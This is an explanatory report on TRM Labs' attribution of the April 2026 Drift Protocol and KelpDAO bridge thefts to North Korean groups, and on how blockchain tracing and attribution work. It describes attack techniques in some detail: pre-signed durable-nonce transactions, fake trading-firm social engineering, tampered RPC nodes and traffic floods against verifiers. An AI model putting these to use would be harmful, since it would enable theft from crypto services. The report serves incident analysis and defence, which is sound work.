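# TRM Labs' Attribution of the April 2026 DeFi Hacks to North Korea and the Evidence of AI Use

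## What was stolen in April 2026, and how?

On April 1, 2026, hackers stole about $285 million in cryptocurrency from Drift Protocol, an exchange, and on April 18 hackers stole about $292 million from a service that moves KelpDAO's token between blockchains. In *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), TRM Labs attributed the thefts to two distinct groups of North Korean hackers. The company also wrote that its analysts had begun to speculate that North Korean hackers might be using AI for reconnaissance and for social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or approving something harmful. Whether North Korea was behind the thefts, which North Korean group carried them out, and whether AI helped are separate questions, and even strong evidence of North Korea's involvement would not show that AI was used.

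TRM Labs traces money on blockchains. It labels addresses with the names of those it believes control them, and sells software that checks payments against the labels. Its customers include cryptocurrency exchanges, whose compliance departments have to keep stolen money out. It also runs the Beacon Network, which alerts more than 30 platforms, including Coinbase and Binance, when flagged money reaches them. Attributions are therefore part of what TRM sells, and in the report where it blamed North Korea for both thefts, it also advised exchanges to run their April deposits through its products. This commercial interest makes other investigators' findings more important, though it is no reason to think the attribution is wrong.

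### How these services hold money

A blockchain is a ledger that a network of computers keeps jointly and anyone can read. Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana are separate blockchains, each with its own currency (Ethereum's is ether, or ETH), and anything recorded on them is "on-chain". Owners hold their assets at numbered addresses. A wallet is the software or device that stores the secret key to an address. Whoever has the key can sign a transaction, and no bank can reverse it later.

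Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is the trading, lending and borrowing of cryptocurrency through programs on a blockchain instead of through a bank or broker. Many of these trades use stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze it, as Circle can with its dollar coin, USDC. Ether has no issuer that can freeze it, so thieves tend to exchange stolen stablecoins for ether quickly.

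Each of the thefts went through either a multisig or a bridge. A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders have signed, so a single stolen key is not enough. A bridge is a service that moves value from one blockchain to another, typically by locking or destroying tokens on the first and releasing the same number on the second.

### The Drift theft

Drift ran the largest decentralized exchange on Solana for perpetual futures. These contracts have no end date and let traders bet on a price with borrowed money. The research firm Four Pillars (2026) estimated that Drift held about $309 million just before the theft.

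According to Drift (2026), an article published four days after the theft, a group of people first approached Drift contributors at a major cryptocurrency conference in the fall of 2025. They presented themselves as a quantitative trading firm that wanted to do business on the exchange. They knew the technology and had verifiable professional backgrounds. Over the next six months, they sought out specific contributors at more conferences in several countries, and the two sides discussed trading strategies on Telegram between meetings. In December and January, the supposed firm opened a vault on Drift, filled in the usual form about its strategy and deposited more than $1 million of its own money.

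Drift believes the attackers used this relationship to get into its contributors' devices. One contributor may have let them in by copying a code repository the group shared. Another installed a test version of what the group called its wallet app. Drift called these findings preliminary and did not explain in that article how access to a device led to the signatures the thieves later used. The group's Telegram chats and the malicious software disappeared just as the theft happened.

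Drift said the people at the conferences were not North Koreans, and it believed they were intermediaries. Michael Barnhart, who leads work on state hackers at the security company DTEX, gave more detail in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026), relaying the view of people close to the investigation. He described three men, two of whom probably did not realize what they had joined. The third probably infected Drift on purpose, since he wiped his Telegram accounts afterwards.

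According to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026), on-chain preparation started on March 11, when someone withdrew 10 ether from Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which pools many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. Hours later the ether began to move, and it paid for the creation of 750 million units of a new token, CarbonVote (CVT). The attackers set up a small market for CVT, which held about $500 according to Four Pillars and a few thousand dollars according to TRM. They then traded the token with themselves for weeks, which is called wash trading, until it had a price history near $1.

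The token had a price but no value, and the attackers could not use it until Drift accepted it as collateral, the asset a borrower pledges against a loan. Drift's Security Council, a multisig with five members, controlled that decision. The attackers got members to sign transactions that looked routine but contained a hidden transfer of control. According to The Hacker News (2026), Drift said in its first statement that it had found no flaw in its own programs and no evidence that anyone had stolen the members' secret phrases, from which a wallet's keys are derived.

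Attackers who trick someone into signing a Solana transaction normally have to use the signature quickly, because the transaction refers to a recent block and expires about 90 seconds after signing unless someone submits it. A durable nonce removes this limit. The transaction refers instead to a number stored in a special account, and it stays valid until that number changes. Solana offers the feature for people who sign on devices that they keep offline. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, explained in *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) that a multisig member who signs such a transaction by mistake can no longer count on the signature expiring, and cannot withdraw it unless whoever controls the special account changes the number. The attackers could therefore collect signatures one at a time and choose when to use them.

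Four durable nonce accounts appeared on March 23, two tied to members of the Security Council and two to the attackers. BlockSec infers that at least two of the five members had signed by then, which met the required number of signatures. The next day, according to PIF Research Labs' *The Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a new wallet made 61 tiny transactions in 29 minutes, for a total of less than a dollar. These prepared it to receive several types of token that Drift held. The wallet was then inactive for eight days.

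On March 27 Drift moved to a new multisig because the council's membership had changed, which cancelled the signatures the attackers had collected. Four of the five signing addresses were new, according to PIF. The new multisig required only two signatures and had no timelock, a compulsory wait between approving a change and executing it. By March 30 the attackers again had the signatures they needed. TRM says the missing timelock made the theft possible, since a wait of even a day or two would have given Drift time to notice. BlockSec adds that members expect administrative requests during a changeover and may approve them more readily. Both BlockSec and Four Pillars describe the move as planned, so the attackers seem to have adapted to it rather than caused it.

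At about 16:05 UTC on April 1, roughly a minute after Drift had made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund, the attackers submitted two of the pre-signed transactions in quick succession. The first proposed a transfer of the administrator's powers and recorded one approval; the second added the other approval and carried out the transfer. The attackers then used those powers in a single transaction to open a market for CVT on Drift at full collateral value, tie the token's price to a feed they controlled, and raise the withdrawal limits far above any amount they could take. They deposited hundreds of millions of CVT and withdrew real assets against it. Four Pillars pointed out that every program worked as its auditors had checked it would. The fault was that two signatures were enough to hand over the administrator's powers.

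TRM counts 31 withdrawals in roughly 12 minutes. PIF also gives 12 minutes for the full sweep, across 18 kinds of token, but wrote that the thieves emptied the main vaults in 10 seconds. Those ten seconds run from the first large withdrawal, at 16:06:09, to the last large one, at 16:06:19. Six withdrawals in that span took about $233 million, roughly four fifths of the total, most of it in JLP, a token that represents a share in a Solana trading pool. At that pace, a program prepared beforehand almost certainly sent the main withdrawals, rather than a person entering them by hand. Anyone can check the withdrawal times on the blockchain, but PIF's tally of what happened to the money next is harder to trust, since it has $463 million leaving Solana, well above the total stolen.

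Estimates of the loss also differ, by about $10 million. BlockSec's figure of $285.3 million counts what reached the attackers' withdrawal account. Drift later published a token-by-token table that totals $295.7 million, and its *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) puts the loss at $295,426,726. The plan values users' balances at prices from 16:06:00, just before the first withdrawal, but uses their positions at 18:31:47, when Drift paused the exchange, to account for people other than the attackers who had withdrawn money by borrowing in the meantime. Those choices may explain part of the gap. About $3.8 million was left, plus an insurance fund of about $20 million that the thieves did not touch. Chaos Labs' *Drift’s Contagion Loop* describes how the damage spread to other Solana products that had placed money with Drift or relied on it.

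### The KelpDAO theft

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether that its holders have committed to securing blockchain networks in return for a yield. The token circulates on several blockchains, and a contract on Ethereum holds a reserve of it. When a holder destroys, or "burns", rsETH on another blockchain such as Unichain, the contract releases the same amount on Ethereum.

The contract cannot read Unichain's records directly. It relies on a message sent through a system built by LayerZero Labs, and on services that confirm the burn took place. These services are called verifiers, or in LayerZero's terms, decentralized verifier networks (DVNs). They read Unichain through RPC nodes, which are servers that return blockchain data. An application can require several verifiers to agree, but KelpDAO's bridge required only one, which LayerZero Labs operated. Anyone who could supply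 that verifier with false data could therefore empty the reserve.

LayerZero (2026), a May 18 report with contributions from the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike, describes how the attackers did this. On March 6 they tricked a LayerZero developer who helped maintain the RPC nodes into copying a malicious code repository. It gave them remote access to the developer's computer, where the security software failed to detect them. They then stole session keys, the credentials that keep a user logged in, from the computer. LayerZero required a second proof of identity at login, but the stolen keys belonged to logins that had already passed that check.

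LayerZero's timeline has no entries for more than three weeks. Between March 30 and April 16, the attackers used the session keys to explore the company's cloud systems. Over the next two days, they tampered with two running internal RPC nodes. The altered nodes sent false responses to the verifier but correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so no alarm went off.

The verifier also consulted nodes run by outside companies, which still had the correct record. At 16:30 UTC on April 18, the attackers flooded those providers with traffic until they stopped responding, and the verifier fell back on the two altered nodes. At 17:35, the contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, in response to a message reporting a burn that had never happened. The theft also hit the lending service Aave, whose *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) gives the same time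 and amount and also reports no matching burn on Unichain. The attackers did not steal LayerZero's signing keys but, as at Drift, obtained genuine signatures on something false.

LayerZero's earlier *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, called the loss a direct consequence of KelpDAO's use of a single verifier. It did not mention the deceived developer, and it put the start of the traffic flood at 17:20 UTC rather than 16:30. The May report supersedes it on these points. KelpDAO replied on April 20 that the single verifier was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). KelpDAO also accused LayerZero of blaming users for a failure of its own infrastructure, as yyctrader reported in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. LayerZero's May report says KelpDAO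 switched from two verifiers to one. It also announces that LayerZero's verifier will no longer sign for any application that relies on it alone, which concedes that the company could have refused before. The dispute does not affect the question of who stole the funds. The theft also set off a run on Aave, where stranded depositors borrowed other coins to get out, according to Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*.

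### North Korea's hacking groups

The intrusion at LayerZero began five days before the on-chain staging against Drift, so the two operations overlapped, and investigators have attributed them to different North Korean groups. Each security company labels the activity it observes in its own way, so one group can have several names: Mandiant uses numbers beginning with UNC, Microsoft uses names ending in Sleet, and CrowdStrike uses names ending in Chollima. TraderTraitor is also called UNC4899, Jade Sleet and Pressure Chollima. LayerZero's report links it to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency, and blames it for the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. TRM and others blame it for the KelpDAO theft. UNC4736 is a different group, also called AppleJeus, Citrine Sleet, Golden Chollima and Gleaming Pisces. A second article in The Hacker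 News (2026) attributes to it a 2023 attack through the software of the phone company 3CX and the theft of $53 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024. CrowdStrike, cited in the same article, describes the group's usual thefts as smaller and steadier. Drift named UNC4736 as its attacker in April, but on June 3 Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant had attributed the theft to UNC6862, a North Korean group with direct ties to others, and did not explain how the two labels relate. Some writers use "Lazarus Group" for all of North Korea's state hackers, and others for only some of them. TRM's report on the two thefts describes the Drift attackers as distinct from TraderTraitor in one passage and from Lazarus Group in another. Mandiant warned in 2023 that North Korean groups share tools and targets, which makes them harder to tell apart.

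The table gives both thefts in order of date, with times in UTC.

| Date | Target | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | Drift | A false trading firm approaches contributors at a conference |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Drift | The firm opens a vault and deposits more than $1 million |
| March 6 | KelpDAO | Attackers deceive a LayerZero developer and take session keys |
| March 11 | Drift | 10 ether leaves Tornado Cash and goes on to fund the CarbonVote token |
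| March 23 | Drift | Durable nonce accounts tied to two Security Council members appear |
| March 24 | Drift | A new wallet rehearses with 61 tiny transactions |
| March 27 | Drift | Drift moves to a new 2-of-5 multisig with no delay |
| By March 30 | Drift | The attackers again hold enough signatures |
| March 30 to April 16 | KelpDAO | Attackers explore LayerZero's cloud systems |
| April 1, about 16:05 | Drift | Two pre-signed transactions hand over the administrator's powers |
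| April 1, 16:06:09 to 16:06:19 | Drift | Six withdrawals take about $233 million; the full sweep lasts about 12 minutes |
| April 1, 18:31:47 | Drift | Drift pauses the exchange |
| April 16 to 18 | KelpDAO | Attackers tamper with two internal RPC nodes |
| April 18, 16:30 | KelpDAO | Attackers begin to knock the outside RPC nodes offline |
| April 18, 17:35 | KelpDAO | The bridge releases 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million |

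## How do investigators trace stolen cryptocurrency and name a culprit?

A blockchain shows which address paid which, how much and when, but not who owns the addresses. To name a thief, investigators trace where the money came from and where it went, and look along that route for an address that someone has already linked to an identity. A mistake in the route or the identity can lead them to name the wrong culprit.

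### Grouping addresses under one owner

A thief can create thousands of addresses for free, so investigators start by grouping addresses that probably have the same owner, which is called clustering. On Bitcoin the most common method is the multi-input heuristic. A Bitcoin payment can draw on coins from several addresses at once, and each address needs a signature from its own key. If one payment spends from addresses A, B and C, the same person or company probably holds all three keys. If a later payment spends from C and D, investigators add D to the group.

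Another rule groups addresses by identifying the change from a payment. A Bitcoin payment has to spend each coin whole, so the wallet returns the surplus to its owner, often at a new address. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) explains that Bitcoin does not mark which part of a payment is the change, so analysts have to guess. Researchers have also lacked reliable data for checking these guesses. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) describes a snowball effect in which a wrong guess merges two owners' groups and the merged group then draws in more addresses.

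European cryptocurrency companies have to report some of their addresses to the authorities, which gave researchers a rare chance to test the multi-input rule. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) compared the rule's groups with those reports. Among the reported addresses, the rule never merged two companies. It linked 71% of the pairs that belonged to the same company, but one large company accounted for that result. Across whole groups, including addresses that no company had reported, 36% of what the rule grouped together belonged together (precision), and the rule found 44% of what belonged together (recall). The rule failed almost completely for some companies.

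Commercial labels had a lower rate of false matches than the bare rule. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) tested labels from Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM Labs, against records from three criminal services that police had seized: the mixer BestMixer and the drug markets Hansa and Wall Street Market. The labels were between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate, and fewer than 0.5% were false positives. Chainalysis could miss most of a service's addresses but rarely included an address that didn't belong to it. Discarding doubtful links would produce that pattern, and may explain the lower rate of false matches. Thomson Reuters noted that the study covered a tiny sample of Chainalysis's data, and the researchers found it hard to generalize when they added a second provider.

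Neither test involved North Korean hackers. The multi-input rule also does not apply on Ethereum or Solana, where the April thefts took place, because those blockchains keep a balance for each account instead of separate coins. Analysts there look for other signs, such as one address that funded a batch of new wallets, or many deposit addresses that forward their money to the same place.

### Following the money backwards and forwards

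A new Ethereum wallet is empty and every transaction costs a fee, so someone has to send it ether before its owner can make a transaction. Attackers therefore find it hard to avoid pre-funding, the money that pays for wallets, tokens and fees before a theft. Investigators trace back from the attacker's wallet to the wallet that funded it, then to the wallet that funded that one. In *LOCARD*, Yu and Knottenbelt (2026) did this for part of the money from the 2025 Bybit theft. They found groups of seemingly separate wallets that led back to the same earlier wallets within three steps, and they expected the network to extend further than they had searched.

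Tracing two wallets back to the same source is weak evidence of a link if that source is an exchange, because an exchange sends money to the wallets of thousands of strangers. A payment also does not prove that the sender and recipient know each other, since anyone can send coins to any address without the owner's consent. The further back investigators trace the money, the more likely it is to have passed to a new owner along the way, perhaps in an ordinary sale.

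Investigators also follow the stolen money forward to the cash-out, where someone exchanges it for ordinary currency. The public trail often ends when the money enters a centralized exchange, because a deposit there only adds to a customer's balance, and withdrawals for all customers leave from the same shared wallets (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Investigators then need the exchange's records to learn who the customer was and where the money went next.

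Stolen money usually crosses bridges between blockchains, and no single blockchain records both ends of a crossing. Some bridges write the same identifier into both records, so anyone can pair them. A study reviewed by Zheng and colleagues covered 13 bridges, ten of which did this, and matched 99.8% of about 80 million transactions. Without a shared identifier, analysts look for a withdrawal soon after the deposit, for slightly less money because of fees and, if possible, at a related address.

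How well that works depends on what the bridge records. On a bridge between Ethereum and the Polygon blockchain, researchers could match only 67.55% of withdrawals of ordinary tokens. The bridge did not record these withdrawals distinctively, and users could collect their money whenever they liked, so the period to search was more than six days for withdrawals, compared with about 24 minutes for deposits. Another study matched 80.8% to 91.9% of transactions on instant exchanges, which swap one currency for another without a public record connecting the two payments. All of these figures give the share of transactions for which researchers found a match. Zheng and colleagues warn against comparing them because each study used a different method to check whether its matches were correct.

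### Mixers and demixing

Mixers are designed to hide which deposit funded which withdrawal. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how the best-known mixer, Tornado Cash, works. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, into a shared pool and submits a scrambled version of a secret number. The program that runs the pool adds the scrambled number to a public list. To withdraw, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the listed deposits without revealing which one. Everyone in a pool deposits the same amount, so the amount does not identify the user. A third party called a relayer can submit the withdrawal and take its fee from the payout, which allows the money to go to a new, empty address.

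Demixing means inferring which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Because the mixer's mathematics is sound, demixing relies on users' mistakes and habits. Some people withdraw to the address they deposited from, and others use a new address but later send money between the two. In *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020), Béres, Seres and colleagues also linked transactions in which the user had manually set the same unusual fee. Cristodaro and colleagues added a timing rule that pairs each deposit with the earliest withdrawal in the blocks that follow it.

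The researchers applied their rules to Tornado Cash on three blockchains, from its launch to August 2024. Reused addresses and direct transfers linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals to deposits. Adding the timing rule raised the share to 34.7% on Ethereum and Polygon and 21.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Most of the links therefore come from the timing rule, which the researchers call speculative. In a busy pool, someone will usually withdraw soon after any deposit, whether or not they made it. The researchers report that chance is unlikely to explain the timing matches, but the test they describe in detail covers direct transfers. They had no list of true deposit and withdrawal pairs to check against, so nobody knows how many links are correct.

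Machine learning has the same problem. In *HiLoMix*, Tu, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 371,181 Tornado Cash transactions. Given about 51 candidate links, the model ranked the correct one in its top three 52% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. But the 4,074 links treated as correct came from rules of the kind just described, so the score partly measures how well the model imitates those rules. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that such rules often catch careless users and miss criminals who are trying to avoid detection.

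Large sums are easier to trace through a mixer. Suppose a thief deposits 5,000 ether in 50 lots of 100, and over the next two days 50 withdrawals of 100 go to a few new addresses. Few other users would produce that pattern, and the match in timing and total amount would be persuasive. A single small withdrawal is much harder to trace. The 10 ether that left Tornado Cash before the Drift theft could in principle have come from any of the 54,493 deposits that users had made in the 10-ether pool on Ethereum by August 2024, or from a later one.

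### Links to earlier thefts

Investigators also look for commingling, where money from one theft mixes with money from another. If coins from two thefts arrive in the same private wallet and leave together, whoever held that wallet's key controlled the proceeds of both.

That person may not be the thief. Hackers often hand stolen money to professional launderers, and TRM Labs wrote in April that Chinese intermediaries were doing almost all of the KelpDAO laundering by then. A launderer may have several clients, so if money from two hacks is mixed at a late stage, that can show only that two thieves used the same service. Mixing before the handover, or in the wallets used to fund an attack, is better evidence of a common thief, though mixing in an exchange's shared wallet is not evidence of one.

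Comparing the attackers' habits with those in earlier cases gives even weaker evidence. Analysts check whether the attackers approached their victims, moved the money or waited before selling it in the same way. In *High Stakes, Low Certainty*, van der Horst, Kho and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, by interviewing 20 experts and analysing incident reports. General methods of attack, which many practitioners consider the more reliable clue, were too common to identify a group. Specific traces gave clearer links but changed quickly. The same difficulty applies to crypto theft, particularly since security companies publish detailed accounts of North Korean methods that other thieves can copy. The reasoning can also be circular, because many of the past cases used for comparison are themselves attributions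 that no court has tested.

### Where the name comes from

Tracing can connect one address to another, but linking those addresses to North Korea requires evidence from outside the blockchain. Prosecutors may list addresses in an indictment after obtaining account records or messages from an exchange or email provider. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes addresses of people and groups it has sanctioned. Police who seize a server or a wallet learn directly which addresses belonged to it. Victims can supply the addresses that received their money and any evidence the attackers left on their computers.

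Tracing companies work from these starting points, giving a known address's label to other addresses that their methods connect to it. They then use the larger set to judge who carried out the next theft. Exchanges, journalists and other companies may repeat the label, so many apparent confirmations can depend on one original identification and repeat its error if it was wrong.

*Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* checked 8,816 addresses that earlier sources had connected with cybercrime. A public dataset had listed one of them as the only known address of the Razy ransomware family, but it belonged to the FBI, which had used it to seize money from the drug market Silk Road. Another 57 were in wallets at exchanges, so clustering outwards from them would have included ordinary customers' money. Even after the researchers filtered out the exchange wallets they could recognize, their initial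 revenue estimate for one type of scam was $6.1 billion, which they took as a sign that they had missed some.

TRM Labs acknowledged in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index*, published in August 2026, that it remains difficult to attribute the activity of state-linked operators such as North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. According to TRM, reliable knowledge comes from a handful of US Justice Department cases, OFAC sanctions and findings by a UN panel of experts, while much public attribution rests on "weak evidentiary thresholds". TRM was writing about IT workers, not the April thefts, but attributions of thefts draw on the same kinds of official sources.

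### Tracing in court

The best-known legal challenge to these methods came from Roman Sterlingov, whom US prosecutors accused of laundering $400 million through a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Prosecutors relied on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software. CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023) reports that Chainalysis's witness told the court she could not provide statistical error rates for Reactor and knew of no peer-reviewed work on its accuracy. Sterlingov's lawyer called Reactor a black box that relied on junk science.

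The judge admitted the testimony anyway under the *Daubert* standard, which US federal judges use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear (Money Laundering News, *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial*, 2024). The jury found Sterlingov guilty. On September 25, 2026, an appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough (Keely, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, 2026).

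The rulings mean that US courts can accept blockchain tracing, but they do not establish its error rate. They also concern one product and one defendant, whose lawyers could question the witness and call their own. Investigators can obtain a search warrant under a lower standard, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* points out, and a company can publish an attribution without persuading a judge. In Europe, *SoK* (Deuber, Ronge and Rückert, 2022) considered it unclear whether such methods can establish even the degree of suspicion that police need for some investigative measures.

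### Evidence from the victim's computers

Blockchain evidence is public and permanent, except for the labels, which usually belong to a private company. But it shows very little about the break-in.

Evidence from the victim's computers can fill that gap. Investigators may find malicious software, the servers it contacted, login records and the messages that deceived an employee. If the software matches a rare program that only one group has used, it can identify the attackers much more directly than a pattern of payments. But attackers can delete these traces, and tools that several North Korean groups share cannot show which one was responsible. Outsiders also have to trust the victim and the security company it hired, because they rarely publish everything they found.

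Wallet trails and malicious software can mislead investigators for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two tracing companies that analyzed the same payments. This holds only if the investigators reached their conclusions separately, because a forensic team that already knows the tracing company's answer may interpret an ambiguous clue to fit it.

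Analysts often attribute a theft with low, moderate or high confidence. In US intelligence practice, these levels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the conclusion is true. An analyst can think a conclusion is likely but have low confidence in it because it rests on a single source. Security companies use the same words without a common scale, and rarely publish how often their past "high confidence" judgements proved correct. Confidence can also differ between conclusions in the same case. In April TRM attributed the Drift theft to North Korea while it was still investigating which North Korean group was responsible.

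### Weighing a clue

A useful way to judge any single clue is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the clue if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the clue by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If an attacker's activity starts at 09:00 in Pyongyang, it fits the start of a working day in North Korea, but also in Seoul and Tokyo, where the time is the same, and in Beijing, where it is 08:00. As an illustration, assume that North Korean hackers begin 12% of their operations in that hour. Assume also that half of the other plausible attackers live in East Asia and do the same, while the other half are equally likely to start at any hour, which gives about 4% for that hour. The average for attackers who are not North Korean is then 8%, so the likelihood ratio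 is 12 divided by 8, or 1.5. Someone who began with a 50% probability that North Korea was responsible should raise it to 60%.

Now suppose the money that paid for the attack came from a wallet that prosecutors had connected to a North Korean launderer. If, again as an illustration, this happens in 20% of North Korean thefts and 1% of others, the ratio is 20, and even odds that North Korea was responsible become a probability of about 95%. But if wrong labels and false links make such a trail appear in 5% of other thefts, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability to 80%. A company that has not measured the error rates of its tracing therefore cannot say exactly how strong its evidence is.

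Analysts can multiply the ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent. Three trails that end at the same labelled wallet all depend on that label being correct, so counting them as separate clues would overstate the case. A ratio also applies only to the question it was calculated for. Two North Korean groups presumably keep similar hours, so a 09:00 start has a ratio of about 1 between them and does not help identify which one carried out a theft.

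## Why does TRM Labs attribute the Drift theft to North Korea?

TRM Labs attributed the theft to North Korea because the attackers prepared it and moved the money much as they had in earlier North Korean thefts. It published this reasoning on April 2, the day after the theft, but the similarities it listed would also fit many other skilled thieves. Investigators later found stronger evidence by tracing the money behind the attack and examining Drift's devices. Their findings make it very likely that North Korea was responsible, but don't establish which North Korean group carried it out.

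### TRM's first case

TRM Labs wrote on April 2 that its initial investigation suggested North Korean hackers were the likely culprits. The headline left out "likely", but the text said TRM was still monitoring signs of "potential state actor involvement". TRM's reasons were that the attackers took their starting money from Tornado Cash, created the CarbonVote token at 09:30 Pyongyang time, moved the proceeds between blockchains, and laundered them quickly and in large amounts. TRM said all of this closely matched earlier North Korean thefts, including the one from Bybit.

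The use of Tornado Cash is weak evidence because thieves of all kinds use mixers. Americans have also been able to use Tornado Cash legally since March 2025, when the US Treasury took it off the sanctions list. The withdrawal would be much stronger evidence if TRM had matched it to a deposit by a known North Korean hacker, but TRM's report did not mention such a match.

The timing adds little to the case for North Korea. The 10 ether from the mixer began to move at about midnight GMT on March 12, which is 09:00 in Pyongyang, and the attackers created the token half an hour later. Both events probably belong to one working session, so they count as one piece of evidence. Midnight GMT was also 8 p.m. in New York, when someone there could plausibly have started work on a theft. The theft itself began at about 01:05 in Pyongyang, but the late hour is not good evidence against North Korea either.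 The attackers moved about a minute after Drift's test withdrawal, so they may have had other reasons to act then. A fairer test would count all the attackers' transactions over the three weeks by hour of the day, but TRM mentioned only the ones from that first morning.

TRM did not say what was distinctive about how the thieves moved the money between blockchains. According to its later report, they exchanged the stolen tokens for the stablecoin USDC on Jupiter, a Solana trading service, and sent the USDC to Ethereum. They then exchanged it for ether, which they spread across new wallets. Almost any thief with this much money on Solana might do the same, because no company can freeze ether. Finer details, such as how the thieves divided the payments, might point to a particular launderer, but TRM published no comparison of them.

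The attackers moved the money unusually fast. *Drift Protocol*, an incident report by Nexus Mutual, which covers losses from crypto hacks, says they sent $232 million in USDC to Ethereum in more than 100 transactions over six hours. TRM noted that most of the transfers were for millions of dollars and that the pace far exceeded even the Bybit laundering. The thieves probably had practice or had planned the transfers carefully, which makes an amateur less likely. But any professional would have hurried, since Circle could freeze USDC at any moment. According to Drift, Circle froze about $3.36 million in three of the transfers. TRM counted the pace as a similarity to the Bybit theft, but a much faster pace is also a difference.

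Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four clues is one and a half times as likely in a North Korean theft as in any other. If the clues were independent, together they would raise the probability that North Korea was responsible from 50% to about 84%. If the bridging and the speed are really one clue, the figure would be about 77%, which could still fairly be called "likely".

TRM's analysts probably began by thinking North Korea was more likely than not responsible. By TRM's count, North Korea took 64% of the money stolen in crypto hacks in 2025, mostly through a single huge theft, so it is an obvious suspect whenever someone steals hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a sensible place to start, though the 64% figure depends on earlier attributions.

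### Elliptic's report

Elliptic, another blockchain tracing company, also linked the theft to North Korea on April 2. According to DL News' *North Korea behind $286m Drift Protocol hack, investigators say*, Elliptic cited the attackers' behavior on the blockchain, their laundering methods and "network-level indicators". Elliptic was more cautious than that headline, writing that "if confirmed", the theft would be the eighteenth by North Korea that it had tracked in 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

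Elliptic's agreement adds little to TRM's case where both companies relied on the same public transactions. The network-level indicators might be an exception, because the term can cover evidence other than the payments, such as the internet addresses from which attackers connect.

### Drift's account and the Radiant Capital theft

On April 5, Drift said with "medium-high confidence" that the attackers were the same people who had robbed the lending service Radiant Capital in October 2024. Mandiant had attributed that theft to the North Korean group UNC4736. The Hacker News reported Drift's confidence as "medium". Drift credited the investigation to SEAL 911, a team of security researchers who help crypto projects during attacks.

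The Radiant attackers began with a Telegram message on September 11, 2024. According to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*, the sender posed as a former contractor and asked for comments on a report, a PDF containing malicious software. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers then prepared programs on four blockchains, ran them on October 16 and immediately removed traces of their software. The Drift attackers also won trust under a false identity, prepared for weeks and deleted their traces as the theft happened. But other careful thieves might do the same, so a similar method is not enough to establish the link.

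Drift also said that money used to prepare and test the attack traced back to the Radiant attackers, and that the false identities overlapped with known North Korean activity. The money is evidence of which group was responsible, because it leads to one earlier theft, while the false identities, as Drift described them, are evidence only of North Korean involvement.

The Record described the first reason differently, saying that investigators had relied on where the stolen funds went. This matters because a shared launderer is weaker evidence than a shared source of funding that the same thief was responsible.

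The claim is hard to check because Drift did not publish the route the money took, especially since the earliest known staging money came out of Tornado Cash. SEAL 911's researchers may have matched that withdrawal to a deposit by the Radiant attackers, though a match for such a small sum would be doubtful without other information. Or they may have traced different money that never went through Tornado Cash, such as the funds behind the 61 test transactions or the fake trading firm's deposit of more than $1 million. A direct trail from the Radiant wallets to either would be strong evidence.

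The connection to UNC4736 also depends on Mandiant having been right about Radiant. Radiant said that Mandiant had high confidence that the attacker was linked to North Korea. Mandiant also named UNC4736, but the stated confidence did not cover that identification. So even if the same people robbed Radiant and Drift, the evidence linking them to North Korea would be stronger than the evidence that they were UNC4736.

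The suspected break-in method is some further evidence that North Korea was responsible. According to Drift, the code repository that one contributor copied may have run hidden software without any warning. The Hacker News noted that North Korean hackers had used this trick since December 2025 in a campaign known as Contagious Interview, in which they pose as employers and give job applicants infected code as a test. But Drift said that security researchers had publicly warned about the weakness since that month, so other attackers had time to learn it.

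### The people who met Drift's staff

Most unusually, the operation used intermediaries to meet Drift's contributors in person. Drift said the intermediaries appeared to have spent months building employment histories, public credentials and networks of contacts. It did not publish their names, their nationalities or the name of the trading firm they claimed to represent.

Most other information about the three men comes from Michael Barnhart of DTEX, whose account was secondhand and partly guesswork. He suspected only one of them of knowingly helping, because that man had wiped his Telegram accounts. But the man might have wiped them in a panic after realizing what he had been part of.

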